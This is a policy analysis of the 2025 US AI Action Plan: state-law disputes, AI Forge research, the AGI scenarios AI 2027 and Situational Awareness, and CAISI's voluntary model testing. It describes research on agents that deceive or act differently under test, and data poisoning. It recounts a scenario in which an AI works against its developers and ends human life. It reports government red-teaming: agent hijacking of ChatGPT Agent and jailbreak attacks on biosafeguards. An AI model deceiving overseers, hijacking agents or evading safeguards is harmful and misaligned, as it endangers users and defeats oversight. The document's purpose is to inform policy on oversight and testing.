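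Publishing a safety framework should also be a small burden for the leading companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before California required it. The law does make it harder for them to drop or ignore their frameworks later, which is part of its purpose.

This evidence does not prove the claim that current state laws slow frontier developers. The claim would be more plausible for a future law that required a state's approval or a long audit before release. Kratsios also argued that companies need "regulatory clarity and certainty", and a developer planning years ahead could reasonably worry about what laws fifty legislatures might pass.

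SB 53 has applied to developers since January 2026, so it offers a chance to test the claim. A model's release under the law proves little, since the developer might have released it sooner without the law. The companies' internal schedules would be much better evidence, because they would show when each model was technically ready, when it went on sale, and whether any delay came from state requirements or from the company's own safety tests, customer demand or shortages of computing power.

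If the rules were a serious burden, outsiders might also see developers release models later in California than elsewhere, or withhold them there, as Vance said some firms had done in Europe. Companies might keep their training runs just below 10²⁶ operations to avoid the law. Comparing each company's compliance costs with its spending on training would help show whether those costs were large enough to change its plans.

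## Two outside readings: a base for oversight, or too little asked

The argument over state laws was mostly between people who wanted rules for AI and people who did not, but the plan itself divided those who wanted rules. Several policy groups that work on extreme risks from AI welcomed much of it as a base for later oversight. More than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights organisations rejected it in advance and endorsed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The rival plan was out by 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its plan, according to New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025).

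### Why some safety groups welcomed the plan

A government needs people who can recognise a dangerous capability and tests they can rely on before it can regulate one. The safety groups that welcomed the plan thought it would help the government acquire both. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), of the legal research group the Institute for Law & AI, listed the testing of frontier models for national security risks first. He wrote that the government needed the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons. The plan recommends recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and other agencies, but it gives those agencies no new authority.

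*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes a similar statement from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Carson thought the plan would increase oversight of AI while avoiding "hard and fast regulations".

Part of the welcome was relief that CAISI still existed. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan and pointed out that CAISI's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers hoped that the plan's endorsement would help CAISI attract talent and work with industry.

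The sentence about regulators exploring evaluations when they apply existing law to AI is the most important one in the plan for anyone who hoped that voluntary testing would lead to rules. An agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can already keep unsafe medical products off the market. With a reliable test of how a model behaves, it could use that power on AI without waiting for Congress. The closest recommended action is for NIST to publish guidelines for agencies to run their own evaluations, including "for compliance with existing law". Bullock also thought that the proposed test sites with lighter regulation could teach regulators how to govern AI.

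This route reaches frontier developers only indirectly. The White House wrote about "regulated industries", and no federal agency had the job of approving general-purpose models. A regulator could therefore regulate a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model well before it regulated the model itself. In the ARI post *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke compared the proposed evaluations to the drug approvals that "have long kept Americans safe". The comparison goes too far, because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, but the plan lets a developer release a model that nobody in government has tested.

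The supporters also compared the plan with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected. Bullock thought the plan's approach to the states was more sensible. He found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that agencies could withhold, and he doubted that the Federal Communications Commission could preempt many state laws. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expected the money at stake to grow, depending on how broadly officials read "AI-related". Chilukuri's forecast proved more accurate when Trump's December order put broadband funding at risk.

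### The research programme that became AI Forge

The safety groups' best evidence is the plan's research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control research aims to keep a system doing what its operators intend, and adversarial robustness is a system's ability to work properly under deliberate attack. Bullock, ARI, IAPS and Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised this part.

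The White House recommended that DARPA, the military's research agency, lead a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted the government's next national AI research strategy to prioritise them, and it asked several departments to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

DARPA's part of the plan became AI Forge. Eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026 with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The resulting research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), cites the plan's recommendation as its mandate and sets fifteen challenges, five for each problem. DARPA released it on 1 June 2026 and asked universities what they could contribute, and nearly 130 replied.

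The agenda's argument for public money is that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. Some of the challenges are:

- On interpretability, DARPA wants to know which mechanism inside a model caused a decision, since many current methods show only that some feature mattered. It also wants ways to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, even when investigators cannot look inside the model.
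- On control, it wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. It also wants secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. Checking every action would slow an agent down too much, so researchers are to study approving only the riskiest actions in advance.
- On robustness, it wants models that tolerate corrupted training data, because a small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden flaw and nobody can vouch for a data set the size of the internet. Another challenge covers groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over one member, close to the work on interactions between agents that IAPS had asked for in July 2025.

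The agenda goes further than the plan on the danger that an AI system might escape human control. DARPA's sandbox designers must assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, for instance because its learned goals have diverged from its operator's. The agenda also mentions agents that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and calls for tests that look for deception. The programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, later listed nine challenges for a second cycle, one of which concerns control over AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

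The programme had made much less progress on funded projects. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit one proposal on one challenge, a governing council invites some teams to present, and the winners have twelve months to produce results. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including labour and overhead, with cloud computing and model access provided separately. One project at the maximum for each of the fifteen challenges would cost $22.5 million. In late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

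AI Forge shows that officials can carry out a recommendation that has no legal force. It is weaker evidence that the plan laid a base for oversight, because the programme funds research and does not supervise anyone. Companies take part by choice, and DARPA tells them that joining will improve their credibility on national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If the research succeeds, regulators could use its methods, since the teams are expected to publish them under permissive open-source licences, but nothing in the programme would oblige a developer to use them.

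### Why critics thought it asked too little

The plan's sharpest critics also point out that it binds no developer, and add that it weakens institutions that can. Staff at the consumer group Public Citizen called the plan a "sellout" in *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*. A week later, three of them made a fuller case in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025). They objected that the plan does not define "burdensome" or "unduly restrictive", so any state that regulates AI has to guess what the federal government will punish. They saw the review of Federal Trade Commission cases as a threat to consumer protection. They also thought the proposed test sites might work "more as exemptions than safeguards", because companies using them would not have to make public disclosures or reduce harm, and would face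 no added liability.

Together, these objections are a serious answer to the safety groups. The White House wanted state legislatures and the Federal Trade Commission, which can impose duties on companies, to do less, and CAISI, which can only make requests, to do more. On this view, the plan increases what the government knows about AI but reduces the power of anyone in government to act on it.

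The critics also doubted that the arrangement would last. Branch and colleagues warned that a later administration could reverse the policy and leave companies with years of litigation. Adam Thierer, who supports the plan's light regulation, also told Iyer that a future administration could easily undo many of its measures, and he wanted Congress to act. IAPS had the same worry about CAISI because no statute establishes it.

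IAPS welcomed the plan, but its researchers made some of the strongest criticisms of what it leaves out. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien wrote that the focus on beating China downplays a danger both countries might share, that of powerful AI systems "operating outside of any human's control". They suggested the two governments might agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language. Their colleague Oscar Delaney wanted American companies to be more open about unreleased models they use internally, and favoured legal protection for employees who report dangers.

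Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, noticed that all three orders of 23 July promoted AI development and none dealt with the plan's security recommendations. She warned that agencies, after cuts to budgets and staff, would face trade-offs that could make the plan hard to carry out.

By comparison, the People's AI Action Plan says little about frontier models. Its launch statement, which the AI Now Institute published, calls for public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all, and leaves concrete proposals to its member organisations. Their main concerns are jobs, energy bills, pollution, discrimination and children's safety online. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, listed catastrophic risks among his reasons for guardrails, but neither he nor the launch statement proposed a specific duty for the companies that train the most capable models. The more detailed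 ideas for such duties came from organisations that had praised America's AI Action Plan.

### Did industry write it?

Before the final text was public, AI Now's directors said that Big Tech interests had written the White House plan. Public Citizen repeated the charge on the day the plan was released.

There is evidence that companies influenced the plan. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* found that, copyright exemptions aside, the administration seemed ready to give the leading developers nearly everything they had asked for. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That total covers all of the companies' lobbying, so it cannot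 show who wrote a particular passage.

Industry influence did not always mean less oversight. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to oversee the testing of models for national security risks, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. In the same submission, Anthropic told officials to expect AI that matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The plan includes such testing but does not mention AGI.

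Groups other than companies also got some of what they asked for. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists several of the institute's own proposals that the White House took up, including evaluations under CAISI, location checks on chips and planning for AI incidents.

Anthropic also failed to get some of what it wanted. It wanted a national requirement that leading developers publicly report their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and it objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. With no national standard in place, Anthropic opposed attempts to stop states from acting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The charge that industry wrote the plan is therefore unproven and hard to reconcile with these refusals. It is much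 easier to show that the plan favours the industry, since it offers developers many benefits and imposes almost no burdens on them.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two camps agree on more than their statements suggest. ARI and IAPS also criticised the pressure on states. Cara Labrador of IAPS accepted that a patchwork of state laws was a real problem but thought any limit on the states should come with federal legislation on dangerous capabilities. On the other side, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which signed the rival plan, told Iyer that the White House plan was "highly unbalanced" but praised its support for evaluations and AI security.

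The safety groups and the critics still disagree about what will happen. The safety groups expect voluntary testing and research to build skills that binding rules will later need, while the critics expect companies to enjoy the benefits and the rules never to come. Bullock praised the plan but wrote that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Janet Egan of CNAS thought that the security of frontier labs might eventually need mandatory requirements. Events would support the safety groups if a regulator used an evaluation to enforce an existing law, or if Congress gave CAISI a statutory basis and the power to require tests. The critics would have been right if CAISI had good tests and developers could still ignore the results.

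The claim that the plan leaves loss of control unaddressed was fair about the risks the White House listed in July 2025, but the research that followed does address the problem. The claim still holds for companies' conduct, because neither the plan nor AI Forge requires a developer to show that it can control a model before using it.

Evidence will not settle how much an AI company should have to do before others accept the risk of its products. Bullock liked planning for AI incidents partly because it makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation". Weissman wanted companies, not their victims, to bear the costs of AI, so he can see a burden on developers as a reason to adopt a rule. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, said in the coalition's statement that nurses opposed the use of patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI. Her objection would apply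 even if most of the products were safe, because the patients had no say.

The same difference affects who should see the results of a test. If the purpose is national defence, a confidential report from CAISI may be enough, since officials can prepare for an attack without telling the public how a model performed. But Kennedy's nurses would learn nothing from such a report about the system their hospital had bought. Public Citizen wants disclosure because the people exposed to AI products bear the harm. Anthropic was closer to the critics on this point, since it asked for standards that the public could verify.

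## What AGI scenarios expected the government to do

The safety groups and the critics disagreed about whether voluntary testing would ever lead to binding rules. Some AGI forecasters expected a much larger change, in which the government would have officials inside the leading AI lab or be running it by about 2027, however light its policy had been a few years earlier. They described this in AGI scenarios, which are detailed, dated stories of how human-level or stronger AI might arrive. The two best known appeared before the White House published its plan.

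Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, self-published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* in June 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, so agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than agreement between works by unconnected writers.

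### Control through a contract

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario as a forecast and stress that they do not recommend the events in it. They wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its own models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, to speed up its research.

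In AI 2027, the government first acts in late 2026, when the Defense Department starts giving OpenBrain more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027 the company shows its unreleased model Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The model is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and the company can run thousands of copies at once. A staffer drafts a memo giving the president options from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the tech industry tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

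In May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the company's models. Some foreign employees lose their jobs or their access. So do some people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

By August officials realise that AI systems now do most AI research. They order OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and they wiretap its employees. They also draw up a plan in case America's lead is in danger. The government could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

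In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against its developers. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands the contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. AI 2027 calls this a form of "soft nationalization". The rivals' leaders support it in return for a place in the merged project.

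Officials gain most of this control by changing a contract, without any new law. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain, leaving only the executive branch. The company also has reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, which can cut red tape, preempt state laws and perhaps slow OpenBrain's competitors. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that taking the rivals' data centres would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted.

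*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* describes the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because in it the government eliminates the leading company's competitors and lets that company absorb their staff and hardware. The objection does not make the forecast less likely, but it shows that a company can benefit from closer government control.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In "The Project," the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the government's role, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected that AI would first become impossible to ignore. By 2025 or 2026, it would earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to automate software engineering and other office jobs, and leading scientists, executives and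 officials would agree that AGI was close.

He expected a frightening event, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons, a model hacking critical systems on its own, or officials discovering Chinese spies in the leading labs. Washington would then ask whether it needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

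Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalisation. He thought the Defense Department might work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs, cloud providers and government might form a joint venture. He expected the labs to agree to merge more or less "voluntarily". The quotation marks are his, and suggest he thought the labs would have little choice.

His evidence is two historical cases in which the government moved suddenly after a long delay. In late February 2020 New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Albert Einstein wrote to the president about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. These cases are weaker evidence that the government would take control of an existing industry,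 because it built the bomb largely from scratch, whereas AI companies already have the models, staff and customers.

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction of the project, not a recommendation. But most of the chapter argues that the project is necessary, which does not make it inevitable. He expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and a government that slow might act only after the secrets had leaked, or choose something much less ambitious.

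### How a company becomes a strategic asset

In both forecasts, a model becomes useful as a weapon, officials see this for themselves, and a theft or a scare then turns a policy question into an emergency. Officials start to treat the lab as a strategic asset that they must protect, keep from China and eventually control. Fear of China also discourages them from stopping the work.

The forecasters differ on how officials find out about advances in AI. Aschenbrenner expected rising company valuations and job automation to make these advances visible to everyone. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its most capable models inside the company, and about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, largely because OpenBrain chose to brief them. The AI 2027 account fits the United States after Trump repealed Biden's reporting requirement, since officials then had to rely more on what developers chose to tell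 them.

OpenBrain cooperates with the government throughout the story, but cooperation fails for practical reasons. The company has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute knows nothing about models used only internally. Outside testers get Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model for the public, one week before its release. When the president asks whether the systems are obedient, the company assures him that they are, and he has no good way to check. OpenBrain's security is designed to stop criminals and insiders, but not the full effort of a foreign state.

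Aschenbrenner's objections apply to any private company. A lab that wanted to delay a training run for safety would need its competitors to delay too, despite commercial pressure not to. He doubted that a company could vet and monitor its staff strictly enough to resist Chinese intelligence. He also did not want an unelected chief executive to command what he expected to be the most powerful military weapon. He thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but not in a year when officials had to make life-or-death decisions every week on ambiguous data.

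Neither forecast shows that government control would solve these problems. In one ending of AI 2027, an Oversight Committee that includes officials votes for a course that leads to disaster, and in the other it votes for caution. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would be competent.

### A ladder of control

The government's steps in the two forecasts form a ladder with five rungs. Each rung makes it harder for a developer to refuse.

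| Rung | What the government does | What happens if the developer refuses | Example from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for information, tests or help | No formal penalty | OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 |
| Condition of sale | Sets terms for companies that want its business | The company loses the sale | Security clearances under the Defense Department contract |
| Binding order | Imposes a duty whether or not the company sells to the government | Legal penalties | The August order to cut internet connections |
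| Staff inside the lab | Places officials in the company's security or management | The company has to fight the government openly | Military and intelligence staff on the security team; the Oversight Committee |
| Takeover | Decides who runs the project or owns the computing power | The company loses control | The sale of rivals' computing power to OpenBrain; Aschenbrenner's merged project |

The ladder ranks demands by how free a developer is to refuse them, not by how much they require. Biden's reporting duty was binding, but it only required developers to provide information. A condition of sale is easier to refuse, but it could require a company to change how its model behaves.

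Governments can also skip steps in increasing their control over AI companies. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, military and intelligence staff join the security team in February 2027, six months before the order on internet connections. The Oversight Committee gets its authority from the same contract that began as an ordinary purchase, so a contract that a company cannot afford to lose can give officials as much control as a law.

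The July 2025 plan uses the two mildest forms of government involvement with frontier developers. Taking part in CAISI's tests is voluntary, and the rule against ideological bias is a condition of selling models to the government. The plan would not place officials inside a lab or have the government take one over.

One recommendation comes closer to the emergency measures in the forecasts. It calls for the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud providers for priority access to their computing power. The department could only ask providers to sign, but a signed agreement could give the military some of the power that the fictional president gets from the Defense Production Act.

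The White House also agreed with the forecasters that advanced AI is a security matter. In a passage Bullock quotes, it wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Steptoe expected at least some new national security regulations. If any applied to frontier developers, the government would again be giving them binding orders.

### What a 2025 document can prove

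The plan's light approach is consistent with both forecasts. *AI 2027* has the government impose nothing on OpenBrain before 2027, and Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to change only around 2026 or 2027. But the plan does not support the forecasts, since a government that never intended to go beyond requests could have published the same document.

In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026) checked predictions from the essay against events. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track, but most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had become looser. Dubach called the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027–28 or the end of the decade.

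At publication, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human coders. They also wrote that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than after it. Everything the government does to OpenBrain beyond awarding contracts happens in the later, more speculative period.

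How officials respond to particular events is a better test of the forecasts than how much they have done by the end of 2027. If they have done little by then, the forecasters could reply that AI had developed more slowly than they expected. But if officials still only make requests after seeing a model that rivals the best human hackers, or after learning that a foreign state has stolen a leading model's weights, the forecasters were wrong about what makes governments act.

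Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that his group's later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", is a recommendation and assumes that the government follows the group's advice. The earlier scenario is therefore the better guide to what he thought officials would do.

### Four disputed questions

The administration, the outside groups and the forecasters disagree on four questions that evidence could help answer:

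1. Is voluntary testing enough? The safety groups and the critics were already divided on this. The scenario of 2025 raises a further problem, that a test before release misses a model that a company uses only internally. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a government test led a developer to delay or change a model.

2. Is it safe to release the weights of the most capable models? The White House left the choice to developers and wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Aschenbrenner thought that open release at the frontier would give superintelligence to China and to terrorists, though he welcomed open models that lag a couple of years behind. Much therefore depends on how dangerous a model is when its weights become public, and on how far defences have advanced by then.

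3. Can companies protect their own models from theft? The plan offers them government help but sets no minimum standard. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). An undetected theft would look the same as good security, so a lack of reported thefts proves little.

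4. Does government control increase as AI becomes more capable? Aschenbrenner thought it inevitable, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it likely, though their fictional president hesitates at nearly every step. The administration argued in 2025 that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which leaves open what it would do at a later one. Public Citizen and its allies feared that officials would go on promoting the industry whatever its models could do. A change of rung after a dangerous capability came to light would favour the forecasters, especially if officials gave that capability as their reason.

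## Does testing by agreement work? CAISI and the American labs

The dispute over voluntary testing is largely about the work of CAISI, a small office. When the White House published the plan, CAISI had been working with OpenAI and Anthropic under testing agreements for almost a year. By May 2026 it had agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations. But in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its results, and it lost two directors between April and July.

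### What the government asked CAISI to do

Lutnick gave CAISI its mandate on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and set six tasks for the renamed institute:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
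- Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These were to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
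- Develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research. The same office tests the companies' models, helps the companies deal with the rest of the government and defends them against foreign regulators.

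The plan repeated some of these tasks and added others. The table covers every recommended action that mentions CAISI, with a few related actions combined.

| Task | CAISI's part | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Leads | Developers; agencies with expertise in these risks |
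| Test adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and compare American and foreign capabilities | Leads | National security agencies |
| Test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Leads | None named |
| Build and update a stock of national security evaluations | Collaborates | National security agencies, research institutions |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Is one of the agencies that should hire them | NIST, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies |
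| Publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Contributes | NIST |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year on building evaluations | Hosts | Federal agencies, researchers |
| Advance interpretability, control and robustness, and organise a hackathon | Collaborates | DARPA, National Science Foundation, several departments, universities |
| Help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Shares the lead | Defense, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies |
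| Write standards for high-security data centres | Contributes | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, industry |
| Include AI in standards for incident response, and advise agencies on incidents | Contributes | NIST, industry, agencies' security officers |
| Share information on AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure | Collaborates | Homeland Security, National Cyber Director |
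| Write an intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Advises | Director of National Intelligence, Defense |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Collaborates | Intelligence agencies, Energy, National Security Council, OSTP |

The White House wanted American models tested mainly to anticipate foreign threats rather than to supervise the companies. It wrote that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By that reasoning, a test succeeds if officials learn of a dangerous capability in time to prepare for it, even if the developer changes nothing. The safety groups that welcomed the plan hoped testing would eventually affect what companies release, which is a harder standard to meet.

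### How a test by agreement runs

CAISI's first agreements date from the Biden administration. On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

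Trump's officials kept this arrangement but changed its terms. On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the plan. According to MeriTalk, these were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five companies. The 2024 announcement was mainly about AI safety and the 2026 one about national security, but in both cases the government obtained models before release by asking for them. The plan's main recommendation on testing thus continued CAISI's existing practice.

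A test begins when a company gives CAISI access to a model, and the company decides when to do so and what the testers receive. Anthropic's cooperation started with consultations and grew until government teams had access to its systems at several stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access matters because a problem is easier to fix before the company settles on a final version.

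Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests or block its answers. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do. Testing it without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the model's weights. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

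CAISI's evaluators then set the model tasks and score the results. Some tests consist of questions, while in others the model works as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in many steps. Agents are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. There was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world when Kapoor spoke to the Associated Press in November 2026.

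Experts from other agencies may join a test, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick had told CAISI to lead. Classified testing may be necessary for weapons, because a tester judging a model's advice on a nuclear weapon has to know the correct answer, which may be secret.

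CAISI reports its findings to the company, and officials learn about the model's capabilities. NIST described the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

### What the tests found in American models

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the 2024 agreements. Some covered advanced models that their developers had not released. But NIST gave the figure after describing tests before release, tests after release and other research, and did not break it down, so the total doesn't show how often CAISI examined a model early enough for its findings to affect the release.

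Two of the early tests led to long public reports written with Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), now called the AI Security Institute. In one of these tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The American team also tested the model's safeguards. It developed an automated grader, a language model that judges another model's responses, and published the grader's instructions in an appendix. The technical report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release, with a summary for general readers, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

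The other report covers OpenAI's o1. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described tests in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. UK AISI's software tests included agent-based tasks. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" did not include AI development, the capability that drives events in *AI 2027*, though his list was open-ended.

Reports like these let outside researchers examine how the government reached its conclusions. They came too late for a customer deciding whether to use a model on its first day, but the delay let a company share an unreleased model without the model's capabilities being made public before launch.

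The best evidence that CAISI's testing has improved an American product comes from July 2025, the same month as the plan. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws.

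CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for software flaws in the product. At first CAISI thought that nobody could exploit the flaws it found, because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following malicious instructions. This test attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

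A 50 percent success rate is high for an attack of this kind, since a criminal could try it on many people. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, so the rate is only a rough guide. The case is strong evidence that government testers can find flaws a leading developer missed, and that the developer will fix them quickly. But it does not show that a test changed a release, because CAISI found the flaws after OpenAI launched the product.

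The public evidence about this test is also subject to selection bias, because most of it comes from OpenAI. CAISI's own announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), credits its research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. A company has much more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix.

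The best evidence of changes made before a release comes from Britain. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent (launched in July) and GPT-5 (launched in August). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that reliably get around a model's protections on more than one request. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some restrictions removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

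The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by further training its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a successful attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that ordinary monitoring would probably have caught the attacker.

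These testers had help that a real attacker would lack, so they could find weaknesses sooner, but their success is weak evidence of how often criminals would succeed. OpenAI credits the biological work to UK AISI, not CAISI. That work shows what testing by agreement can achieve with deep access, months of time and repeated attempts, rather than what CAISI has usually done.

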